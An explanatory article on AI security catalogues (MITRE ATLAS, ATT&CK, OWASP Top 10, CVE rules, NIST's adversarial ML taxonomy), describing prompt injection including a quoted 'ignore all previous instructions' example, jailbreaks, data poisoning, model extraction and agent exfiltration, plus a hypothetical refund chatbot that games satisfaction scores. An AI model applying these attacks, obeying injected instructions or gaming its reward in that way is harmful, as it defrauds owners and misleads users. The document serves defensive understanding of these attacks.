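# Security catalogues of attacks on AI systems: MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 lists and their relation to misalignment

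## The security practices behind the catalogues

Security catalogues of attacks on AI are public lists of ways people can make a machine-learning system leak information, fail or work against its owner. Security bodies have published them since 2020. The best known are ATLAS, a knowledge base from the American organisation MITRE; two lists of ten risks from OWASP, one for applications built on large language models and one for AI agents; and a taxonomy from NIST, the US government's standards agency. MITRE and OWASP had catalogued dangers to ordinary computer systems for years before they turned to AI, and they kept the same vocabulary and approach to evidence in their AI catalogues.

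### MITRE and ATT&CK

MITRE is a not-for-profit research and development organisation whose sponsors include the US Department of Homeland Security. In 2010 it opened part of its own working network to researchers looking for better ways to spot intruders. One team played known hacking groups, assumed to have already broken in, and another hunted for them. To measure whether the hunters were improving, MITRE needed an orderly list of what real intruders do once inside, and that list became ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the project's own account of its design, dates the first version to September 2013 and the public release, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics, to May 2015. By October 2026 the part covering corporate networks had grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

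ATT&CK is a large table. Each column is a tactic, an attacker's goal at one stage of an intrusion, and lists techniques for reaching that goal. Under "credential access", for example, one technique is to extract stored passwords from the operating system. A sub-technique specifies exactly where in Windows they are stored, and a "procedure" describes how a particular group extracted them and with what tools. Technique pages also cover detection and prevention, so defenders can use the table to check which attacks their own company would notice. But Strom and colleagues warn against using it as a checklist. For instance, ATT&CK includes a common Windows command that displays a computer's network settings because intruders run it, but support staff also run it all the time, so an alarm on each use would be useless.

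MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", which is broadly right, although the curators may also admit techniques with no reported use. Strom and colleagues sort the evidence for a technique into four grades, from strongest to weakest: behaviour that public sources report in actual attacks, behaviour that only private sources report, behaviour that is probably occurring but goes unreported, and behaviour with no reported use. Techniques in the last grade are typically methods published by a red team (specialists who attack an organisation's systems with its consent, as a test), and the curators weigh how useful each one is and how likely attackers are to adopt it. Some entries are therefore forecasts, but the curators have decent reasons for including them, since most incidents never become public and attackers have copied published research before.

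A catalogue built from reported attacks also tends to lag behind them. For years ATT&CK's tactics mostly described intruders who steal information. MITRE added a tactic for destruction and disruption in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had made the gap obvious. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited where few or no attacks have been reported, as perhaps with building control systems. People can borrow ATT&CK's structure there, but they may have to fill it largely with theory and red-team work, and MITRE would not call the result an ATT&CK model. This limit matters for ATLAS, which reuses ATT&CK's layout in a field with far fewer reported intrusions.

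### OWASP and the web Top 10

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an international non-profit founded in 2001 with tens of thousands of members, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*. Since 2003 it has published a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. OWASP describes the list as an awareness document for developers, and says it has become a sort of standard that companies use for compliance, training and security products.

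OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the eighth edition of the list, uses test results that security firms donated for more than 2.8 million applications. For each type of flaw, the editors calculated the share of applications with at least one instance, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. They also scored how easily attackers can exploit such flaws and how much technical damage follows. The order depends on more than prevalence. Broken access control, which lets people reach data or functions they have no right to, ranks first and turned up in 3.73% of applications on average, while cryptographic failures rank fourth and turned up in 3.80%.

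The data determine eight of the ten places. Practitioners choose the other two in a survey because, as the editors put it, examining the data is "essentially looking into the past". After a new kind of flaw is discovered, it can take years to develop a test that finds it reliably at scale, and some risks may never show up in tests. In 2025, survey respondents put poor logging and alerting back on the list. They also overwhelmingly named supply-chain failures, meaning compromises of the outside code and tools that developers build on, as a top concern. That category ranks third, with the fewest occurrences in the data of any category on the list but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact.

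An ATT&CK entry describes something attackers do, whereas a place in the OWASP Top 10 reflects a judgement that developers should deal with one class of flaw before others. Expert opinion can put a class on the list when there is little data on it.

### Weakness, vulnerability, technique, risk, incident

Security specialists distinguish between five words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech, and an old attack on websites illustrates the differences. Many web applications keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If the application puts whatever a visitor types directly into the query, the visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it.

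The careless pasting is a weakness, a type of mistake that can occur in many products. MITRE keeps a public list of such types, the Common Weakness Enumeration or CWE, and OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives SQL injection, number CWE-89, as an example. The same mistake in a particular version of a particular shop's software is a vulnerability, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines as a specific instance of one or more weaknesses, in a specific product, that someone can exploit to do harm. A technique is what the attacker does with the vulnerability. ATT&CK has no separate technique for SQL injection because Strom and colleagues regard it as one variety of a broader technique, exploiting a public-facing application. Risk also takes likelihood and severity into account, and OWASP's 2025 ranking of risks includes SQL injection in a wider category, injection,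 which came fifth. An incident occurs when somebody actually types the malicious text and copies the customer list.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public record of vulnerabilities. Its partner organisations, many of them software makers, give each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and a short record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a partner should assign a number when the product falls within its remit, the matter is or soon will be public, and there is "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. No attack needs to have taken place. If the partner still cannot decide after an honest effort, it should lean towards assigning a number. The record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected.

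That is a low bar, so there are many CVEs. Disclosures for 2026 had passed 100,000 by the middle of November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Known exploitation is much rarer, so counting CVEs as attacks gives a total that is wrong by orders of magnitude. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) gives figures from Google's threat researchers, who counted 10,740 disclosures in August alone but only 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

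### Attacks on AI systems

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, where ordinary software gets it from rules that a programmer wrote. This opens up new places to attack. The first CVE number for a machine-learning component in a commercial product came in 2020, according to Microsoft, which worked with MITRE that year on the forerunner of ATLAS and argued that securing machine learning is "an infosec problem". These are the attacks that recur in all the catalogues, with invented examples:

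| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it | A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves | Someone plants malicious files labelled "harmless" in a collection that an antivirus firm trains on |
| Model extraction | Queries a model many times and builds a copy from the answers | A rival reproduces a paid translation service from its output |
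| Attack on training-data privacy | Works out from a model's behaviour what, or whose, data it learned from | A stranger gets a model to recite a private phone number from its training text |
| Prompt injection | Supplies text that makes a language model act against its developer's intentions | A web page contains hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward the user's mail |
| Jailbreaking | Words a request so that a model drops its safety limits | A user obtains instructions for forging a prescription by asking for a scene in a play |

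Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, and writers divide them in different ways. In the broad sense, prompt injection covers both text that a user types and text hidden in material the model reads, so many jailbreaks would count. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection as a weakness, is narrower and concerns how a developer's program assembles the prompt. According to the entry, jailbreaking or text from an untrusted third party may have a different root cause.

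The entry's example is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker enters a number followed by an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem about parrots. The program pastes this into its prompt, and the chatbot writes the poem. The mistake resembles SQL injection, and MITRE classes both under the general heading of injection. In this simple example, a long-standing defence against injection also works, which is to accept only input that looks like a CWE number. But most chatbots are meant to accept free text, and a language model often cannot distinguish its developer's instructions from anyone else's. MITRE advises developers to run the same test several times because the same prompt can produce different answers.

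Such flaws reach the CVE list. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page, in a European vulnerability database, includes a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's tracker). A later GCVE listing had only 19 vulnerabilities under this weakness, the newest from August 2026. That must be an undercount, if only because some injection attacks belong under other weaknesses.

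The CVE rules also limit which flaws are listed. Partners may not base an assignment decision solely on whether a product uses AI, so AI products qualify in principle. But under the rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, which seems to exclude many jailbreaks. Partners also should not assign a CVE number to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available, which excludes any flaw a laboratory finds in a model it has never released.

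An agent is an AI system that chooses steps, such as sending mail or running code, and carries them out with tools, often with little human review. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing letters is misusing it, even though the chatbot works as built. Misalignment means that a model pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, which can occur without an attacker. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses the word "incident" broadly, for attacks on AI systems and for harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

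### Threat models

Before defenders choose protections, they usually write a threat model, which states what they are protecting (the asset), from whom (the adversary), and what the adversary can do (the capability). NIST's draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities, and also by what the attacker knows.

An online shop might have a customer-service chatbot that answers questions, looks up orders, reads product reviews and can grant refunds of up to $50. One asset is the refund money. One adversary is a customer who wants money she is not owed and can only type messages to the bot. She might try prompt injection, telling the bot that a manager has already approved her refund or that its rules no longer apply. A rival seller who never talks to the bot but can post reviews could instead hide instructions in a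 review, which the bot reads while helping somebody else. A filter on customers' messages would not catch these instructions. An adversary who can slip examples into the bot's training data could teach it to refund anyone who mentions a certain phrase. The asset is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different defence.

The shop can also lose money without an adversary. Suppose it trained the bot to earn high satisfaction scores, and the bot learned to refund everyone who complains because people with refunds give high scores. Two of the three parts of the threat model are then blank. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines an attacker as an actor who tries to reach behaviour or resources outside the bounds that the product intends for that actor. Its actors include services as well as users, so a model that broke into the payroll might qualify as an attacker on a literal reading, but the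 refund bot would not, since it never exceeds its $50 permission.

A security team would have trouble filing this case under any of the older schemes. There is no intrusion to report to ATT&CK's curators, and perhaps no flaw that a standard test would find. Someone may have seen it only in an experiment, or only argued that it could happen. Attacks on AI posed a milder version of this problem in 2020, when few had been recorded in the wild. Anyone who compiles a catalogue has to decide, explicitly or by habit, how much evidence of a danger is needed to include it.

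## Demonstrated attacks: how MITRE built ATLAS

Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which later became ATLAS, in October 2020. They filled it largely with demonstrations because few attacks on AI were on record. An attack could qualify if someone had made it work against a real product, and it mattered little whether that person was a thief or a researcher.

### The 2020 matrix

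Microsoft had asked 28 businesses about the security of their machine-learning systems, and 25 answered that they lacked the right tools. Security analysts tended to think of attacks on models as a problem for the future, though academics had been warning about them since 2004. The analysts' existing tools included scanners, which can recognise a malicious program by its fingerprint, and code checkers, which can find a programmer's mistake. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) explained that neither kind of tool can find the flaws in a neural network, because they lie somewhere in its thousands or millions of numerical parameters.

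In an interview it published for the launch, MITRE lists eleven other contributing organisations: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, Two Six Labs, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the universities of Toronto and Cardiff, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020) credits Blake Strom, lead author of the ATT&CK design paper, among Microsoft's contributors.

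In 2019, Microsoft had published a general list of ways machine learning fails. Microsoft aimed the matrix at a narrower audience, the analysts who watch for intruders, and copied ATT&CK's layout because those analysts already knew it. Mikel Rodriguez, who ran MITRE's AI centre, said in the launch interview that the matrix should start from real threats because people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability will "never get anywhere". This is a sensible rule for a security team with limited time, but it leaves out any danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

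The matrix also leaves out accidents and covers only malicious actors. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, said in the same interview that AI can cause disruption either because a system fails or because a malicious actor makes it misbehave. He was fairly relaxed even about malicious actors. He thought people often overstate the risks of AI, and cited a power industry saying that the squirrel is the electric grid's most dangerous adversary.

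MITRE's *Things to keep in mind before you use the framework* describes the matrix as a first attempt that lists "only known bad", prescribes no definitive defences and does not rank risks. An analyst could learn from the matrix that people had stolen models and poisoned training data, but not which posed the greater risk.

### What counted as a case

The matrix came with case studies. MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the collection, sets three conditions for new ones. The attack must exploit a vulnerability that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, the three properties that security specialists traditionally protect. The target must be a commercial system in actual use. The contributor must have permission to share the information or have already published it.

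The page describes 11 cases, and researchers or red teams carried out eight of them. The other three are:

- Twitter users who in 2016 coordinated to feed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, until it repeated the abuse and Microsoft shut it down within a day
- an unknown person who uploaded many altered copies of one piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service where security firms share malware samples, so that several firms' products began to label files as that ransomware even though most of them would not run
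- attackers who got past a facial recognition system by feeding it prepared video in place of the phone's camera

MITRE applied its conditions loosely. In one case, two researchers reproduced GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was releasing in stages, by collecting similar data and training their own model. They worked from public documentation and did not access OpenAI's systems. In another, a researcher gained access to the private code of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, because a misconfigured server let anyone register an account. MITRE notes on the case's page that this involved no machine-learning technique, and concludes that AI companies need ordinary security first.

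Four of the 11 cases also list no public source. Two are Microsoft's tests of its own products, one is a test by MITRE's red team, and the fourth is the facial recognition fraud. The teams that ran the tests presumably knew what had happened, but outsiders have to rely on their accounts. An academic paper on the same attacks would normally have to include enough detail for others to repeat them.

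### How the matrix works

In spring 2021 several more organisations joined for a second version, and the project took the name ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Christina Liaghati of MITRE told Eidson that the project needed a stronger name for more people to adopt it (*MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). The ATLAS website opened that June.

The columns of the matrix are tactics, as in ATT&CK, and run roughly in the order of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in the June 2021 version came from ATT&CK, as did several techniques, according to the release notes in MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). The other two tactics cover steps with no counterpart in an ordinary intrusion. They are now called "AI model access" and "AI attack staging", according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training site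 CyberDefenders.

AI model access is about how close the attacker gets to the model. Someone who can only send it questions is in a much weaker position than someone who has the file with all its parameters, but even that limited access is useful. Many companies let other software query their models through an interface (an API). The ATLAS entry on this, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of, describes how an attacker with legitimate access to the API can use it to learn what kind of model is behind it, check that a planned attack works, and then deliver the attack.

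In AI attack staging, the attacker prepares the attack. The attacker might train a proxy model to practise on in place of the target, search for inputs that the target will misjudge, or build a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers. Much of this can happen on the attacker's own computer, where the victim cannot notice it.

The matrix lists techniques under each tactic. In the 2020 version, MITRE coloured the techniques specific to machine learning orange and left those taken directly from ATT&CK white. It included both because, in the real attacks it analysed, some people used only ordinary intrusion methods, some used only machine-learning methods, and some combined them.

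Some borrowed techniques gain new uses when the target is a model. Intruders have long bought internet domains, for instance to host a fake login page. The ATLAS version of this technique, as copied by MISP, a platform for sharing information about threats, adds a use specific to AI. Large training datasets often consist of lists of web addresses, and some of the sites on those lists no longer exist. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put poisoned examples where the original pictures or text used to be, and anyone who later downloads the dataset will train on them.

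ATLAS also has sub-techniques and mitigations (defences against a technique). The 2020 matrix had no mitigations, but by late 2023 MITRE had a draft set, which it defined to include general security concepts as well as classes of technology. Each case study breaks an attack into steps and links each step to a technique. From October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), each technique's page also showed the case-study steps that used it, so a reader could start from a technique and look up the evidence for it.

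ATLAS and ATT&CK share most of their columns but relatively few of their techniques. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques, found explicit ATLAS cross-references for only 33, and had to match the rest by general similarity of purpose. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added AI-focused techniques of its own, so the boundary between the two is also moving. The campaigns MITRE added at the same time include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. AI helped the attackers in that case, whereas it is the target in most ATLAS entries.

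### An attack on an Azure service

One of the early cases is an exercise in which Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal service of Azure, the company's cloud business. MITRE's account is brief, and it predates some of the current vocabulary. In terms of today's matrix, the steps run roughly like this:

| Tactic | What the team did | Technique, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the target model | Researching the victim's use of AI |
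| Initial access | Got in with a valid account | Using a legitimate login |
| Collection and exfiltration | Found the model file and the necessary training data, and took them | Stealing the files behind a model |
| AI attack staging | Searched methodically for inputs that the model would misjudge | Crafting adversarial examples offline |
| AI model access | Reached the live model through an exposed API | Using the model's normal interface |
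| Impact | Sent the live model the inputs that had worked offline | Evasion |

The detail about taking data comes from a separate summary of the case in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. A typical ATLAS method for the first step is to read what the victim has published. According to CIRCL's copy of the entry, organisations often train a publicly available model design on their own data, so an attacker who learns which design they used can build a more realistic proxy.

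In the Azure exercise, the team did not need a proxy because it had the model itself. This made the fourth step much easier, since the team could test as many inputs as it liked without querying the live service, then send only the ones that worked. A defender who monitored only the API would have seen a few odd requests at the very end. There was a better opportunity to stop the attack earlier, when an ordinary account was able to open the model file. Limiting what each account can open is a standard security precaution that is not specific to AI.

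In CyberDefenders' version, the model allocated cloud resources automatically, and the team built a copy of it by sending it many queries, then used the copy to get the model to approve requests it should have denied. The description of the service may well be right, but the account of the theft contradicts MITRE's, which is more trustworthy because it credits Microsoft as the source.

In another early case, two researchers did rebuild a model from its answers. Proofpoint, an email security company, sold a filter that scored incoming messages and left the scores in the message headers, where recipients could read them. The researchers collected these scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, the scores ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. Experimenting on their copy, the researchers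 found that words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. They then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through. The flaw received a CVE number, and the record lists the case as an "exercise".

Microsoft concluded from attacks of this type that attackers usually steal a model in order to evade it. A defender who treats theft only as a loss of intellectual property would miss the evasion attack that usually follows.

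### Growth since 2021

ATLAS grew slowly at first. It had the same 30 techniques in October 2021 as in June, and two more case studies. The later figures come from MITRE's release notes for September 2025 and, for the release of 27 May 2026, from CyberDefenders:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
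| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques. That matches the last row if the count includes sub-techniques. It also counts 35 mitigations, up from 26 in September 2025.

A release in November 2025 raised the number of techniques in ATLAS from 66 to 84, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. That is half as many new techniques in about two months as in the previous four years. The growth partly reflects new kinds of product to attack and partly more people writing entries, so the totals are a poor guide to how many attacks are taking place. MITRE started a project in 2024 for companies to help expand ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit it with helping to add or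 develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS is still less than half the size of the corporate part of ATT&CK.

### Language models and agents

The original matrix mostly concerned classifiers, such as malware detectors and face recognisers. In November 2023 MITRE and Microsoft added techniques for systems built on large language models, and MITRE (2023) named three new case studies that the techniques were based on.

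In the first, a malicious website could take control of a user's ChatGPT session if the user had a plugin that read web pages, and could then send the attacker the conversation history. This is prompt injection through material the model reads. In the second, PoisonGPT, researchers altered a ready-made language model so that it returned false facts, and uploaded it to the largest public collection of models, where others could download it.

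The third case was MathGPT, a website that used GPT-3 to answer maths questions by turning them into computer code and running it. Users could make the site run code of their own choosing by phrasing a question as an instruction, and a researcher used this to obtain the secret key with which the site paid for GPT-3. The researcher also asked the site to compute something forever, which took it offline for a couple of days, as Liaghati recalled in *The Need For Diverse Perspectives In AI Security With Dr. Christina Liaghati*, an episode of the podcast The Secure Developer. The site's owners fixed the flaws after learning of them.

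The next large batch came in September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes two new techniques that exploit language models' tendency to make things up. The attacker finds out which non-existent things a model tends to recommend, then creates them. For example, if a coding assistant keeps suggesting a software package that does not exist, the attacker can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for programmers to install it. ATLAS includes the model's error, though it is accidental, because an attacker can take advantage of it.

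The same release added "generative AI model alignment" to the mitigations. Colter and colleagues use the term to mean training a model, for instance on human feedback, to comply better with safety, security and content policies. A mitigation in ATLAS stops a technique from working, so alignment appears there as a defence against outsiders. They also warn about people who download a model with public parameters and retrain it to remove its safety training. In both cases the danger comes from a person who wants the model to behave badly. ATLAS has no separate entry for a model that behaves badly even though everyone involved wants it to behave well.

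MITRE next turned to agents, since a person who tricks an agent can get it to act as well as talk. Its September 2025 release, prepared with the security company Zenity, added more than a dozen techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents. An attacker can plant text in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, or plant it only in the current one. He can discover which tools the agent has and what triggers it to act. If the agent can search a company's documents, he can have it look for passwords. He can also steal data through the agent's own tools, for example by having it send an email, so that the theft looks like normal work.

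MITRE moved to monthly releases in 2026 and created a faster process for analysing new incidents. An early subject was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) examined in February. Cunningham and Dotter describe software that MITRE is preparing to let companies rehearse attacks on their own systems, beginning with prompt injection against an internal chatbot. This fits the original idea of the matrix quite well, because a company that rehearses an attack finds out whether it works on its own systems.

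### Technique maturity

Since September 2025 MITRE has labelled techniques by the strength of the evidence that somebody can use them. It calls this technique maturity, and there are three labels:

- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it is effective against a realistic AI system.
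- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

Proofs of concept in academic journals would generally count as feasible, the Proofpoint exercise is a demonstration, and the VirusTotal poisoning is a real incident. In 2026 MITRE added a filter to the website that lets users display techniques by label. The release notes that introduced the labels do not include the number of techniques with each one.

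The labels resolved an ambiguity about what ATLAS includes. An early description, MITRE's *ATLAS*, listed three sources for its contents: real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". A November fact sheet, MITRE (2023), mentioned only the first two. It is unclear whether MITRE's practice had changed much in between. Academic results are now explicitly included again under the "feasible" label, so readers can set them aside if they want to.

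According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK, the catalogue's curators choose published research that resembles what adversaries commonly do. They can compare this research with years of reports on real intruders. No such record existed for AI systems when ATLAS began, so its curators had to judge attacks more by whether they worked and less by whether anyone was likely to try them.

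A single incident is enough for an attack to be labelled "realized", so the label doesn't indicate frequency or cost. ATLAS also has no equivalent of ATT&CK's grade for behaviour that is probably occurring but goes unreported. If banks were suffering an attack without disclosing it, and it had otherwise appeared only in red-team exercises, ATLAS would still label it "demonstrated" until someone reported it.

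The definition of "realized" also requires a threat actor. If a hundred real shops reported having the over-generous refund bot from the previous section, the evidence would be better than for many attacks in ATLAS, but without a threat actor there would be no technique to label.

### Researchers and criminals

One objection to ATLAS is that it largely records what security researchers can do. Eight of the 11 early cases came from researchers or red teams, and so did the three that MITRE publicised in 2023. Researchers have the time, skill and professional interest to find clever attacks, but a criminal who wants money may never use them.

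Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, replied for MITRE on the podcast that "AI-enabled systems are being attacked today." Her main example was the facial recognition fraud from the early collection. Two people in China bought headshots and personal details on the black market and turned the photographs into crude videos in which the faces blinked, opened their mouths and turned slightly. They then bought cheap phones and modified them to present these videos in place of the front camera's picture. A tax authority's system accepted the faces as real citizens logging in. The pair used this access to file fraudulent invoices and stole $77 million over two and a half years.

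Facial recognition was essential to this crime, but Liaghati added that the recognition system had not really failed, since nobody had designed it to handle such videos. She said that in many of the real attacks MITRE was seeing, the models worked as designed and the weakness lay in how people had connected them to everything else. Attackers were choosing the easiest routes and had little reason to use the sophisticated methods that researchers had discussed for years. She expected those methods to become more common as defences improved.

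So part of the objection still stands. The reply shows that criminals attack systems containing AI, but it gives much less reason to think that they use techniques peculiar to AI, which are the main reason for a separate catalogue. ShadowRay, a case that ATLAS added in 2024, fits the same pattern. Unknown attackers spent seven months breaking into computers that ran Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines. They stole sensitive information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues report an estimate of almost $1 billion for the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time. The attackers did not need to know anything about machine learning. They got in because one part of Ray did not check who was sending it commands. Ray's developers disputed whether this was a vulnerability, and security scans did not check for it.

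Liaghati (2025) again presented recent malicious attacks in *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk at NIST. The examples in the talk's summary include attacks on the systems that host AI, rather than the model itself, and attacks on generative AI that need no action from the user. The latter are closer to what ATLAS was built to describe.

There were exceptions from the beginning. The people who corrupted Tay and the VirusTotal data were not researchers, and both cases are data poisoning, an attack highly specific to machine learning. Neither group needed much expertise. Tay's users only had to talk to it, and whoever uploaded the ransomware used an existing tool to produce the variants. Attackers seem to go after the model when that is the easy route, which makes Liaghati's forecast more plausible.

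A catalogue that listed only attacks criminals had already used would also be of little use for a new kind of product. The MathGPT researcher could have run up charges on the site's account but reported the flaw instead, and it would be odd to leave the technique out for that reason. The bigger problem with relying on researchers is that they test what they can access, such as public websites, downloadable models and their own employers' products. An attack on a bank's private fraud detector is harder to demonstrate legally, so its absence from ATLAS would be weak evidence that nobody has carried one out. Since 2024, MITRE has tried to fill such gaps with a scheme that lets companies share incidents anonymously.

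## Literature review and proof: NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning

NIST's taxonomy can include an attack that nobody has tried on a commercial product, because NIST draws mainly on published research. Researchers can attack models they trained themselves, so they depend less on access to private systems than MITRE's contributors do.

The taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. NIST circulated a draft forerunner in 2019, a year before MITRE's first matrix, and that draft built on existing surveys. Full editions followed in January 2024 and March 2025. For the 2025 edition, numbered AI 100-2 E2025, Hamin and five co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the literature, talked to experts and did their own research. They cite more than 440 works, a small part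 of a field in which a July 2024 search had found over 11,000 papers from the previous three and a half years. They aim to cover "the most widely studied and currently effective attacks", so the selection depends a good deal on their judgement.

### How NIST sorts attacks

The 2025 edition first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It then classifies each attack by the stage of the model's life at which it happens, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows.

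An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation) or extract private information. These are traditional goals in computer security, and for generative AI the taxonomy adds a fourth, misuse, which means getting past the restrictions on what a model will produce. The attacker's capabilities range from controlling the training data or source code to only being able to query the model. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack almost nothing, and in a gray-box attack something in between.

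Two attacks illustrate the scheme. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail, hoping its spam filter would learn from them and let later malicious mail through. In the invented attack on the online shop, a rival seller hides instructions to the customer-service bot in a product review.

| Dimension | Poisoning Gmail's filter | Prompt injection through a review |
|---|---|---|
| System and learning method | Predictive; a classifier trained on labelled examples | Generative; a language model trained on large amounts of text |
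| Stage | Training, which continued after release | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity: malicious mail counts as harmless | Integrity: the bot pays a refund it should refuse |
| Capability | Control of some training data | Control of a resource that the model reads |
| Knowledge | Probably black-box | Black-box |

If the review told the bot to reveal other customers' orders, the technique would be the same but the goal would be a privacy compromise. The edition's index therefore lists indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) under availability, integrity and privacy, each time as NISTAML.015. The index lists 23 such numbers in 36 places. ATLAS arranges techniques by the steps of an intrusion, which suits an analyst following an attack in progress. NIST's arrangement is more useful for finding everything that could expose a model's training data.

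### What research papers and incidents can each show

Researchers described the poisoning of spam filters in 2008, about eight years before the campaigns against Gmail. A catalogue that listed only attacks seen in real incidents would have had no entry for this one until those campaigns began.

Some attacks might never produce a recorded incident. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis. The attacker may need only ordinary queries, so the hospital probably wouldn't notice. The literature also contains many white-box attacks, which few real attackers could carry out. Hamin and colleagues include them because these attacks test a system against the worst case.

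A literature review can also include mathematically proven results. Differential privacy, a method of adding calibrated noise during training or to published statistics, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result. It therefore also limits how well membership inference can work, even with methods not yet invented. But the limit depends on a parameter, and organisations often set it loosely to keep their results accurate, as the 2020 US census did. Hamin and colleagues note that the actual privacy protection in such cases is difficult to estimate.

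An incident record, on the other hand, can include attacks too simple to interest a researcher, and it can show what they cost. It also covers attacks that belong to different academic fields. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so the costly ShadowRay break-ins would largely fall outside its scheme. Incidents also show which conditions matter in practice. Hamin and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world and give Gmail, the Tay chatbot and VirusTotal as three documented cases. All three systems kept learning from what strangers sent them, so attackers could poison them after release.

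### The 2026 draft

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition, numbered SP 2400-102 E2026. Comments close on 18 December. The main change is more coverage of agents, whose security took up less than a page in the 2025 edition. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and defences against them, and the draft adds a separate index for those attacks.

An index affects how people use the taxonomy. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, its first author, Apostol Vassilev, said that numbered entries would help companies build products that check compliance. With an index for agents, a buyer could ask a vendor whether it had tested its agent against a particular entry. NIST was already gathering material in January, when it asked how organisations secure their agents in a request for information printed in the Federal Register (2026). The request cited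 the 2025 edition as a guide to adversarial machine learning in general.

The draft uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general, so "agentic SI attacks" are attacks on AI agents of any ability. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI but did not change the legal definition. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date, but the agency last modified it on 30 September 2026. The draft's keywords still include "artificial intelligence", and GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report from Congress's audit office, uses the old term throughout its summary.

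The new edition still focuses on the attacker. Its abstract describes a hierarchy that includes "life cycle stages of attack, and attacker goals, objectives, capabilities, and knowledge", wording that Hamin and colleagues used in 2025. Neither the abstract nor NIST's announcement mentions harmful behaviour without an attacker. The 2025 edition explicitly excluded flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy".

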